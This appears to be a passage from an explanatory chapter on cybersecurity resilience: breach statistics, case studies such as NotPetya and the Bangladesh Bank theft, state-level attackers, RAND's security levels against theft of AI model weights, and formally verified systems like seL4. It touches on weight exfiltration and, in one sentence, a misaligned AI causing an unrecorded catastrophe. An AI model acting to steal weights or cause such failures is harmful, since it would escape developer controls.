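Recovery may also bring back data the attacker changed. If an intruder changes some of a clinic's allergy records in March and the clinic finds out in June, the backups from April and May contain the false records too. NIST warns that attackers may use the confusion of a recovery to get back in.

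Rehearsals reveal problems that are easy to miss on paper. The clinic might find that its emergency plan is stored only on the server, or that nobody on duty at the weekend has permission to disconnect the server.

### Will anyone notice in time?

A defence that only delays an intruder is useful if somebody stops him before the delay runs out. The security consultant Winn Schwartau made this the basis of his book *Time Based Security* (1999). Let P be the time the protection holds, D the time until somebody detects the attack, and R the time they then need to stop it. The defence works if

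P > D + R.

The jeweller's safe meets this condition as long as the alarm goes off immediately, because the safe can hold out for 30 minutes and the police need ten.

Computer networks often fail it. Suppose an intruder needs 72 hours to get from the receptionist's computer to the backups, and the clinic needs 12 hours to shut him out once it knows about him. The latest figure for D comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the break-ins that this Google-owned company investigated in 2025. The median time to detection was 14 days, or 336 hours, up from 11 days the year before. With that figure,

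D + R = 336 + 12 = 348 hours,

and the intruder reaches the backups eleven and a half days before anyone stops him.

Some intruders are unlucky, of course. To save the backups, the clinic has to detect the intruder within the first 60 hours. If he were equally likely to give himself away in every hour, a median of 336 hours would mean that the clinic detects him in time with a probability of

1 − 2^(−60/336) ≈ 12%.

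To raise this to 90%, the clinic would need a median detection time of about 18 hours. These figures are rough because real intruders don't give themselves away at a constant rate.

Mandiant's median could be too high or too low for a given organisation. It leaves out intrusions that a company's own staff stopped within the hour and those that nobody has found yet. It also combines very different attackers. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases of North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs.

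A more serious problem is that the figure includes cases in which the victim first learned of the attack from the attacker, as happened in 44% of ransomware cases. An intrusion that ends with a ransom note after five days counts as a fairly quick detection, even though the defenders' alarms failed to catch it and the damage was complete.

Some criminal groups now specialise in breaking in and pass the access to a second group, which carries out the main attack. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A company that leaves a minor malware alert until the next morning may therefore give an extortion gang the whole night to act. Spies tend to be slower and quieter. Intrusions involving a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they can't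 find out how such an intruder got in.

The clinic can lengthen P instead of shortening D. An attacker who works only over the Internet cannot reach a disk in a locked cupboard, however long he goes unnoticed. He can wait until the evening when the practice manager plugs it in, but if she rotates several disks, he can ruin only one at a time.

### How much do extra layers help?

*Defence in depth* means arranging several defences so that one failure doesn't give the attacker everything. Suppose the intruder has to get past the login check, the boundary around the server and a separate password on the backup system, and each of these fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail in

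0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks.

If a single cause, such as an administrator's password that works everywhere, defeats all three defenses, they can fail together in as many as 10% of attacks.

Even a rare common cause makes a large difference. Suppose 1% of attackers get hold of the administrator's password, and each layer still fails 10% of the time overall. Against the other 99% of attackers, each layer must then fail about 9.1% of the time, so all three fail in

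0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.1% of attacks.

That is about 11 times what it would be if the layers were independent. A fourth layer that accepts the same password would lower it only to about 1.0%. Coral's seven hidden keys have the same problem.

The 1% also assumes that attackers come across the password by chance, whereas one who has studied the clinic will go after it deliberately.

Mandiant's cases include several such common causes. Many organisations use one central system to check every login, and an attacker who controls it can create administrator accounts. Many also run dozens of virtual servers on one physical machine, and criminals who encrypt that machine's storage lock all of them at once. Mandiant advises companies to disconnect their backup and server-management systems from the central login system.

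### How common are breaches?

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents from the year to October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were confirmed breaches, meaning that someone obtained data without authorisation. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches. The report found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, and that the median payment was $139,875.

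These percentages describe a collection of cases, so they can't show how likely a company is to suffer a breach. Nearly a hundred organisations contribute cases, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. The collection leaves out victims who told none of them. Verizon acknowledges that secrecy hides many of the details, and that reporting rules affect comparisons between industries.

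Differences in reporting may have a large effect on these figures. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), 96% of healthcare incidents were confirmed breaches, compared with 34% in finance. Hospitals may really lose data in almost every incident, but many countries also require them to report lost patient data, which would make those incidents more likely than others to appear in Verizon's data.

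A random sample is better for estimating a rate. The UK government interviewed 2,180 businesses and 1,081 charities for its *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, and found that 43% of businesses and 30% of charities had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. These figures include phishing emails, which 85% of the affected businesses had received. Only about 1% of all businesses had been hit by ransomware. The survey also misses breaches and attacks that businesses don't notice. Among large businesses, 74% had identified a breach or attack, partly because they attract more attacks and partly, probably, because they have staff who look for them.

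Estimates of cost differ even more. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM studied 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches and put the average cost at $6 million. In the British survey, a business's most disruptive incident of the year cost about £1,600 on average. IBM's sample included only organisations that had lost data, whereas the British average includes many businesses that only had to delete a suspicious email. A firm can use IBM's figure to estimate the cost of a serious breach, though figures from companies of its own size would be better. Multiplying $6 million by 43% would badly overestimate its yearly risk.

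The sources also differ on how attackers get in. Attackers exploited a software vulnerability in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied and 32% of Mandiant's cases. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 computing and security managers at organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks, the share was 18%, and malicious email and phishing together accounted for half. Some of the difference is because Sophos asked only about ransomware, and some is probably because managers' memories of an attack differ from investigators' reconstructions. A company choosing between faster updates and better email filters could find support for either in these figures.

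### What lets victims recover?

Backups are the main reason a company can refuse to pay a ransom. Mandiant describes a shift towards "recovery denial", in which criminals find and delete the backups before encrypting anything else. It recommends keeping copies offline or in a form nobody can alter, and using separate machines to clean and test restored data.

Just as banks can reverse many fraudulent transfers, the owner of a stolen key can cancel it. If the doctor on holiday finds that someone has borrowed her smart card, the clinic can cancel it and issue a new one within minutes, but this doesn't undo whatever that person has already read.

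Once somebody discovers how an attacker got in, the software's maker can release a patch for every customer, which mostly helps those who have not yet been attacked. But Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities on a US government list in 2025, and that a full fix took a median of 43 days. Kutscher (2026) estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers start using a vulnerability an average of seven days before a patch exists.

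Insurance spreads a loss over many policyholders, as long as they don't all suffer it at once. Insurers are wary of attacks that could hit thousands of customers together, and often exclude acts of war. When the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya, a destructive program that spread in June 2017, its insurers argued that their policies didn't cover a Russian military attack. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled the following year.

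All of these mechanisms depend on something the attacker hasn't reached, whether a disk, a bank, a software company or an insurer with money left. The shipping company Maersk nearly had no such thing to rely on.

#### Maersk and NotPetya

NotPetya spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, which Maersk used in its Odessa office. It looked like ransomware, but its makers could not restore the files, so paying the ransom would not have recovered them. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence.

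The journalist Andy Greenberg reconstructed Maersk's recovery in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that store user accounts and decide who may access what. Each copied its data to the others, so any one could serve as a backup for the rest. This would have worked if a few had failed, but NotPetya wiped them all within hours, except for one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected from the network.

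The Ghanaian office's Internet connection was too slow to send the data to England, where the recovery team was working, and nobody in the office had a British visa. An employee therefore flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London.

Maersk's chairman later reported that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Meanwhile, staff handled about 80% of normal volume by hand. The attack cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million, around 1% of its revenue that year. A great deal of money, loyal customers and a lucky power cut helped the company make an impressive recovery. The 150 copies would count as a very deep defence if they failed independently, but a single program could reach nearly all of them.

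#### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves inside the computer network of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, totaling $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept part of its reserves. The orders passed authentication on SWIFT, the international payment network, because the thieves had the bank's own credentials. The US government later blamed North Korean hackers.

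The thieves timed the orders for a Thursday night, just before the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time the staff there understood what had happened, it was the weekend in New York, and the following Monday was a holiday in Manila, where most of the money had gone. The thieves had also disabled the printer that kept a paper record of each transaction. These steps lengthened both D and R in the timing condition.

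The New York Fed held back 30 of the orders, worth $850 million. Luck played a part, because many of them named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. Another $20 million went to Sri Lanka, but a bank along the way questioned a misspelling of "foundation" and the money came back. The other $81 million reached Manila. Much of it left the bank there even after Bangladesh had asked for a stop, and disappeared into casinos. Bangladesh later got back about $15 million. The loss was therefore about

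951 − 850 − 20 − 15 = $66 million,

or 7% of what the thieves had tried to take. The case shows how much protection a slow payment system with several independent banks can give, even when the first bank's defences have failed completely. It also shows where the protection ends. Once the money had become cash and casino chips, no bank could reverse the transfer.

### Which losses are permanent?

Nobody can take back data once strangers have copied it. In 2020 a hacker tried to extort money from Vastaamo, a Finnish company that ran psychotherapy centres, and published some of its patients' therapy notes. When the company refused to pay, he wrote to the patients and demanded €200 from each. Around 33,000 people had records in the stolen database. A backup would have preserved Vastaamo's copy of the notes, but it would not have kept them private. The company went bankrupt in 2021, and a court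 sent the hacker to prison in 2024.

No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in the largest such theft up to that time. The FBI said North Korea was responsible. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive reported that investigators had frozen less than 4% of the money. Bybit borrowed enough to cover its customers' balances and stayed open. Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt in 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins. It later found 200,000 of them in an old wallet, but its customers waited ten years for partial repayment.

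Ordinary companies can also fail after an attack. Code Spaces, which stored software for other firms, closed in 2014 after an intruder got into its cloud account and deleted the data and most of the backups, which the company kept in the same account. The British haulage group KNP, whose oldest firm had been in business for 158 years, suffered a ransomware attack in 2023. It had insurance, but it couldn't restore its financial records in time to satisfy its lenders, and about 700 people lost their jobs. KNP already had financial difficulties, so the attack may not have been the only cause of its collapse.

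#### Deaths in hospitals

A hospital can restore its records and income after an attack, but some of its patients may have died in the meantime. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compares US hospitals hit by ransomware between 2016 and 2021 with other hospitals over the same period. It uses records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

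Admissions and visits fell by roughly a fifth in the first week of an attack, as hospitals cancelled operations and sent ambulances elsewhere. The patients who still come in may be sicker than usual, which makes deaths hard to compare, so the researchers looked at people who were already in hospital when the attack began. About 3 in 100 such patients normally died in hospital, compared with about 4 in 100 during an attack. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

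The design handles the change in admissions well, but the result depends on a small number of deaths and may not hold for younger patients. The study also leaves out people who died in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital. Doctors have a plausible explanation for the effect, which is that staff without computers wait longer for test results and can't see what medication a patient takes. The clinic's printed list of allergies is a small defence against the same danger.

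#### Jaguar Land Rover

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover discovered an intrusion at the end of August 2025 and shut down its systems to contain it. The timing condition requires this kind of quick response, but the shutdown also stopped the factories. Production didn't begin to restart until 8 October, more than five weeks later.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies major attacks for the insurance industry, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were small suppliers that had no orders, even though no one had broken into their own networks. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no insurance against such an attack. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan so that the company could support its supply chain.

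The £1.9 billion estimate comes from a model and was made before the recovery was complete, and some of the lost production may simply have moved to later months. Even so, the attack hurt the British economy much more than it threatened the company's survival. Jaguar Land Rover has a rich parent company, the Indian group Tata, and a government that couldn't easily let it fail. A supplier with 40 employees and a month's cash has neither, and segmenting its own network better would not have helped.

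### Who is left to report?

Companies often suffer breaches and generally survive them, as security practitioners point out, but the people who report this work at companies that survived. Suppose ransomware hits 1,000 companies and 50 of them close. A survey the following year would reach only managers at the other 950, all of whom would report that their company had recovered. The result would be the same if 500 had closed. Sophos interviews managers at organisations that have been through an attack, so its survey probably has this problem to some extent, and the British government's survey can't include businesses that no longer exist.

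The damage from attacks is also often exaggerated. Articles and sales brochures have claimed for years that 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack. The US National Cyber Security Alliance, usually named as the source, disowned the figure in 2017. Researchers could get a better figure by comparing closures among attacked companies, including those that have since disappeared, with closures among similar companies that were not attacked. They need this comparison because some attacked companies would have closed anyway, as KNP's case suggests.

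Survivors' reports are more reliable evidence of how recovery works than of how often it works. Greenberg could explain how Maersk rebuilt its network because people at Maersk could tell him, and the hospital study was possible because Medicare kept its records while individual hospitals lost theirs. Some people fear that a misaligned AI could cause a failure that leaves no one unaffected to record it, and no such report could include that failure.

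## What do defenders do about the strongest state attackers?

The leading intelligence services can break into almost any organisation they care enough about, and some of the people who defend against them say so openly. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) is a blunt official example. The board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied the problem for 18 months and concluded that nobody could defend with confidence against the most sophisticated attacks. It sorted attackers into six tiers:

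| Tiers | What the attackers can do | The board's advice |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Use flaws that are already public | Keep them out with ordinary defences |
| III and IV | Find new flaws and write exploits for them | Defend, and limit the damage when defence fails |
| V and VI | Create flaws in well-protected systems, with billions of dollars and years of work | Deter them |

The board put only a few countries in the top two tiers, among them the United States, China and Russia. In its Cold War example of a created flaw, Soviet agents bugged 16 IBM typewriters at US diplomatic offices in Moscow and Leningrad. They replaced a bar inside each typewriter with a lookalike that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post nearby, so encrypting the finished letters would not have helped. The Americans learned of the operation only because a friendly intelligence service tipped them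 off. Even then, the search took months, with about 25 engineers working six days a week and X-raying the machines.

The board thought that protecting every military system against such attackers was neither feasible nor affordable. It proposed protecting the nuclear forces and a small part of the conventional forces, perhaps 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds, and cutting those conventional forces off from the networks everyone else used. The isolated aircraft would be slightly less capable on an ordinary day without the network, but they could still fly after an attack had disabled the rest, so an enemy would have to expect retaliation.

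In *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014), then a researcher at Microsoft, makes the same concession as a joke. He reduces all threat models to "Mossad or not-Mossad", after the Israeli intelligence agency. He says a good password and some caution with strange emails are probably enough against everyone else. Against Mossad he suggests magical amulets, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, and expects both to fail. His serious complaint is that researchers study exotic attacks while ordinary people still have no easy way to make strong passwords they can remember.

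### Is the concession an excuse?

Several readers objected when Schneier (2015) quoted the essay in his blog post *Mickens on Security*. One worried that it encourages people to give up. Another pointed out that former intelligence staff can sell their techniques to criminals, which makes the distinction between Mossad and other attackers less clear.

A third reader argued that encryption is worth having even if an agency can get around it, because it makes mass surveillance expensive. Suppose an agency has $10 million to spend. If reading one person's unencrypted messages costs a cent, it can watch a billion people. If it has to break into each phone at a cost of $10,000, it can watch

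$10,000,000 / $10,000 = 1,000 people.

The encryption doesn't protect those 1,000, but it protects nearly everyone else.

The Defense Science Board had stronger evidence that weak basic defences matter. In military exercises, the department's own *red teams*, people who attack a system to test it, always got into its networks using methods from the lowest two tiers. They typically caused so much disruption that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the attack. So the department was failing to stop attackers it could have kept out.

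Weak basic defences also help the strongest states. The board noted that these attackers use the simplest method that works, which hides them among ordinary criminals and keeps their best tools secret. Suppose a zero-day is worth $10 million to an agency in future operations, and each use carries a 5% chance that someone discovers it. Each use then costs the agency an average of

0.05 × $10,000,000 = $500,000,

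whereas a stolen password costs it almost nothing. A target with good basic defences makes the agency choose between risking the zero-day and going elsewhere.

The department also couldn't claim that it lacked the money. The board roughly estimated that better defences against the low and middle tiers would cost under $50 million a year and show results in 6 to 18 months. The protected strike forces would cost more than $500 million a year and take three to five years. The concession about the top tiers is realistic, but it doesn't justify delaying the cheaper work.

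### What takes the place of prevention?

NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (SP 800-172, 2021) sets security requirements for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive government information. It applies to those facing an *advanced persistent threat*, a skilled and well-funded attacker who keeps trying for months or years. Like NIST's guide to cyber-resilient systems, it is designed for cases where the attacker gets past the outer defences.

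Some of the requirements limit what an attacker can gain from one intrusion. For example, two people must approve critical operations, so a single stolen login isn't enough. If the clinic adopted this rule, nobody could export the whole patient database without approval from both the practice manager and a doctor. Organisations should also vary their components so that one exploit doesn't work everywhere, and search for intruders who haven't set off an alarm.

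NIST also requires measures that confuse and mislead the attacker. The clinic could invent a record for a cabinet minister who has never been a patient. No employee has a legitimate reason to open it, so if anyone does, the clinic has probably found a snooper or an intruder, even one whose tools no alarm would detect. A decoy like this, called a *honeypot*, works only while the attacker can't tell it from a real record.

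### Could an AI developer keep a state out?

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, asked what it would take to stop attackers from stealing an advanced AI model. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions, and the developer can't take them back. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five categories of attacker and a security level (SL) to match each:

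| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular updates, more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted access to weights, honeypots, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
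| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is how much the state wants the model. The leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted agreed fairly well about the lower levels but very little about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. The public record can't settle this, because many of the national security experts said most of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

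The number of layers shows what RAND was aiming for. If an attacker got past any one layer half the time, and the layers failed independently, he would get past two layers 25% of the time but past eight only about 0.4% of the time. As with the clinic's layers, a common cause, such as a bribed engineer, would make the real figure much worse. A state can also try again. If each operation had a 5% chance and the state ran 20 independent ones, it would succeed at least once with a probability of

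1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Weights do have one property that helps the defender, which is that they take up a lot of space. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets only ten gigabytes a day leave the building. Copying all of them would take

2,000 / 10 = 200 days,

even if the thief could use the whole connection. That is longer than the 122 days for which Mandiant's median espionage case went undetected. But if he could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, he would need only 50 days. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought they would fail to stop theft and would get in the way of legitimate work.

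Limits on outgoing data protect the ideas behind a model much less well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to these ideas and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

#### Progress towards the highest level

A developer can store spare copies of the weights offline, but a model that serves customers has to receive questions and send answers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for data centres that would run trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into parts and connects them with *data diodes*, devices that let data through in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended. Publishing the design is progress, but it is a long way from showing that a working data centre can withstand an attack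 by a state.

Money and time are further obstacles. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach SL5. Nobody can add a secure building or a trusted supply of hardware at short notice, so a developer that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start on both now.

Some developers have had much simpler problems to fix. In the talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, although she expects this to become rarer. A developer that allows this doesn't even meet RAND's SL2 benchmark.

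#### Which states do developers leave out?

Developers also make this concession in their safety policies. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, activated in May 2025, covered criminals, most insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, for example with new chains of exploits, and the few other groups with comparable resources. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale in 2025 and recommended no security level above SL4, which leaves out top-priority operations by the most capable states.

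Anthropic said it excluded these attackers because testing should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. On this reasoning, theft might be quite likely but would do little damage. That could be right for a model that only helps with things a government's own experts can already do. If a later model could do something those experts couldn't, the only reason left for the exclusion would be the cost of stopping the attackers, and the risk would be far greater.

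### Why haven't states done their worst?

States that nobody can keep out don't necessarily do all the damage they could, and have mostly used their access to spy or to prepare for possible later attacks. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had got into American energy, water, transport and communications networks, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis.

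The Defense Science Board relied on deterrence to prevent the worst attacks. Let G be what a state would gain from an attack, q the chance that the victim identifies the state and retaliates, and R what the retaliation would cost it. The state holds back if

qR > G.

If a state steals files, R may be only some sanctions and a few criminal charges against officers who will never stand trial, so even a q close to 1 may not deter it. If it blacks out a country, R may be a war, and a 10% chance of war may be enough to deter it. This fits the board's observation that spies had sometimes been detected or deflected but "almost never deterred".

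The board thought q would be high for a devastating attack. A large attack takes planning and uses several routes, which usually leaves clues, even though a single intrusion may be hard to trace. To make R credible, the board wanted a range of responses, from cyberattacks through the protected conventional forces to nuclear weapons as a last resort. Cyber weapons make poor threats because demonstrating them shows an opponent what to fix.

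Other explanations fit the same quiet record. A spy who destroys a network can no longer read what is on it. Damage can also spread to the attacker's own side, as when NotPetya hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. And a state may be saving its access for a war, in which case the quiet so far is little evidence of what will happen once one begins.

The attacks states have carried out are somewhat more informative. Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in 2015, and the United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet program to damage Iranian centrifuges. Neither victim had nuclear weapons, and both were weaker than their attackers, as we would expect if deterrence works. But weak states have also attacked strong ones. The US government blamed North Korea for wiping computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, and responded with sanctions. The attack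 was costly for one company but far too small to start a war. Deterrence may therefore limit the severity of states' attacks more than their frequency.

The evidence for diplomacy is weaker. In September 2015, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. American criminal charges against Chinese officers and a reorganisation of China's military may explain part of the fall. By 2018 the US government was accusing China of breaking the agreement.

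The board was confident in deterrence only because the attackers in the top two tiers were a few states with a great deal to lose. It didn't expect the threat of retaliation to deter terrorists or lone attackers, and wanted ordinary defences to keep them out. This works as long as the attackers who can't be deterred are too weak to get past those defences.

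## Where does security demand near-certain guarantees?

Deterrence, extra layers and quick recovery can all allow some attacks to succeed. Some engineers can't accept that, so they try to rule out whole kinds of failure in advance. This work is called *high assurance*, and it seeks proof or near-certainty that a system meets a stated security property. That goal is close to Coral's view that a primary defence should simply work.

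### Every strategy within a budget

Cryptographers define secure encryption with a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of them and hands over the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. He may also ask for encryptions of any other messages he likes. Since a blind guess is right half the time, his success is measured by his *advantage*:

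advantage = | P(he guesses correctly) − ½ |.

Let n be the length of the key. The encryption is secure if every attacker whose computing time grows no faster than some power of n has only a *negligible* advantage, one that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. An advantage of 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n² is not, because the attacker could repeat the attack often enough to benefit from it.

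The definition places no limit on the attacker's method, so it covers methods nobody has invented yet. An attack tree, by comparison, estimates the cost of only the attacks its makers thought of. The definition does limit the attacker's computing time, since anyone with unlimited time could try every key. It also limits what the attacker can see, so it doesn't cover a spy who films the keyboard.

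Nobody has proved outright that the ciphers in everyday use meet this standard. For many schemes, cryptographers instead prove that anyone who could win the game could also solve a mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. The scheme is then secure if the problem is hard, but nobody has proved that it is. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. The main evidence that these problems are hard is that many clever people have tried and failed to solve them quickly.

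Surviving years of study is sometimes misleading evidence that an encryption scheme is secure. In 2022 the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a US encryption standard, in about an hour on one processor core, although researchers had studied its underlying problem for eleven years. Some encryption doesn't rely on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, but its key must be random, as long as the message, and never reused, which makes it impractical for most purposes.

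### What did the seL4 team prove?

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof about working software in *seL4*. seL4 is a *kernel*, the part of an operating system that has complete control of the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine every program on the machine. The team kept it small by running components such as device drivers outside it, as ordinary programs. It had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written in the processor's own instructions.

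The team first wrote a specification, a mathematical description of what each kernel operation should do. They then proved that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification permits.

The proof allows programs running on the kernel to do anything within their own memory, so it holds whether they are harmless, faulty or malicious. No program can therefore crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or take it over with an overlong input like the one in lc's fingerd example. The proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL verified every step.

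The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest spent on tools and methods. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. Other people's use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects before the team began to verify the C code in earnest, and verification found another 144.

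The group has since extended the proofs to security properties and more kinds of processor, and they now run to more than a million lines (Andronick 2022, *The seL4 Verification Journey*). One of these properties is confidentiality, which means that a program can't learn information it has no permission to see. Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors by mid-year, and *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced that the company Proofcraft had finished it.

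All these results depend on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- The hardware works as its makers describe, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The few hundred lines of assembly code are correct.
- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a proper initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, as many network cards do, don't overwrite the kernel.
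- For confidentiality, secrets leak only through channels that the mathematical model includes. It leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

Much of the proof's value comes from the list, which lets a reviewer concentrate on a few specific places instead of searching thousands of lines for an unknown flaw. The specification is another place to check. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the code and easier to reason about, and that the proof eliminates whole classes of bugs.

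Tests of compilers support that answer. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a tool that found 325 bugs in various C compilers by feeding them random programs. One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a proof of correctness. The tool found bugs in CompCert only in an unproved part and in its model of the hardware. It found none in the part the proof covered, after six years of processor time.

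### Could professionals hack a proved helicopter?

In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to build vehicles with such methods. Its threat model assumed that attackers knew the full design and source code but had no physical access, and that the hardware was correct. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, explain that it focused on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once.

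At the start, a red team of professional hackers had six weeks with the original vehicles. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They could also take over the flight-control computer of a much larger aircraft, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, according to the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*.

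The engineers then rebuilt the most important software and ran it on seL4. They left the camera software unverified and put it in a separate partition with Linux, an ordinary operating system. Cofer (2018) confirms that the red team received all the design documents, source code and analysis results. The team had another six weeks but couldn't break in remotely.

The organisers also gave the red team full administrator rights in the Linux partition, as if a break-in had already succeeded. The team still couldn't escape the partition or disturb the helicopter's operation. In a test on the quadcopter, they attacked from inside the partition mid-flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

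A state might spend years on an attack, so the red team's failure after six weeks is limited evidence on its own. The proofs also cover attacks the team never tried. Testing still contributed to the result, because the simulated attacks revealed weaknesses that the engineers could fix before deployment (DARPA, 2025).

The proved properties were also narrower than a guarantee that nobody can stop the aircraft. For example, the engineers proved that the quadcopter acts on every genuine, correctly formed command that reaches it. The proof doesn't cover commands that never arrive, so an enemy could still block them by jamming the radio.

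Adoption has been slow. Thirteen years after HACMS began, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* still covered tests of the approach as news.

### Top evaluations and one-way links

The Common Criteria have seven *evaluation assurance levels*, which indicate how thoroughly the developer and evaluators have examined a product. At levels 6 and 7, the evaluators check that the product resists attackers with High attack potential. At level 7, the developer must also write the security policy and overall design in mathematical form and prove that they agree. The evidence for the code can be less formal.

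Klein and colleagues quote an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for level 6, or

8,700 × $10,000 = $87 million

for a kernel the size of seL4. They argue that a full proof costs less and gives much more assurance. They had a proof to promote, but they had also recorded how long it took.

One of the few products to reach level 7 is a data diode from the Dutch company Fox-IT. A typical data diode is a fibre-optic cable with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. A power station can use one to send readings from its turbines to the head office. Someone who takes over every computer at the head office still can't send a command back along the cable, because nothing at that end can emit light into it.

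This guarantee depends on a few physical parts instead of thousands of lines of code. But the head office can't confirm that a reading arrived, so the power station may have to send everything several times. The diode also doesn't protect against a technician who carries an infected memory stick into the station.

### One in a billion

In 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three, and a single low-voltage switch kept the bomb from exploding, as Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, recounts. In 1968 the Pentagon set numerical limits on such accidents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) keeps essentially the same ones:

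| Situation, before anyone sends the arming signals | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| An accident such as a crash or fire | 1 in a million per accident |
| The ordinary explosive inside goes off at one point | 1 in a million that the nuclear yield exceeds 4 pounds of TNT |

Engineers could not confirm these figures by testing, because to be 95% confident that the chance of an explosion is below one in a million, they would need about three million realistic crashes without one. Weaver, an engineer at the weapons laboratory Sandia, explains that designers instead rely on parts whose behaviour in an accident they understand.

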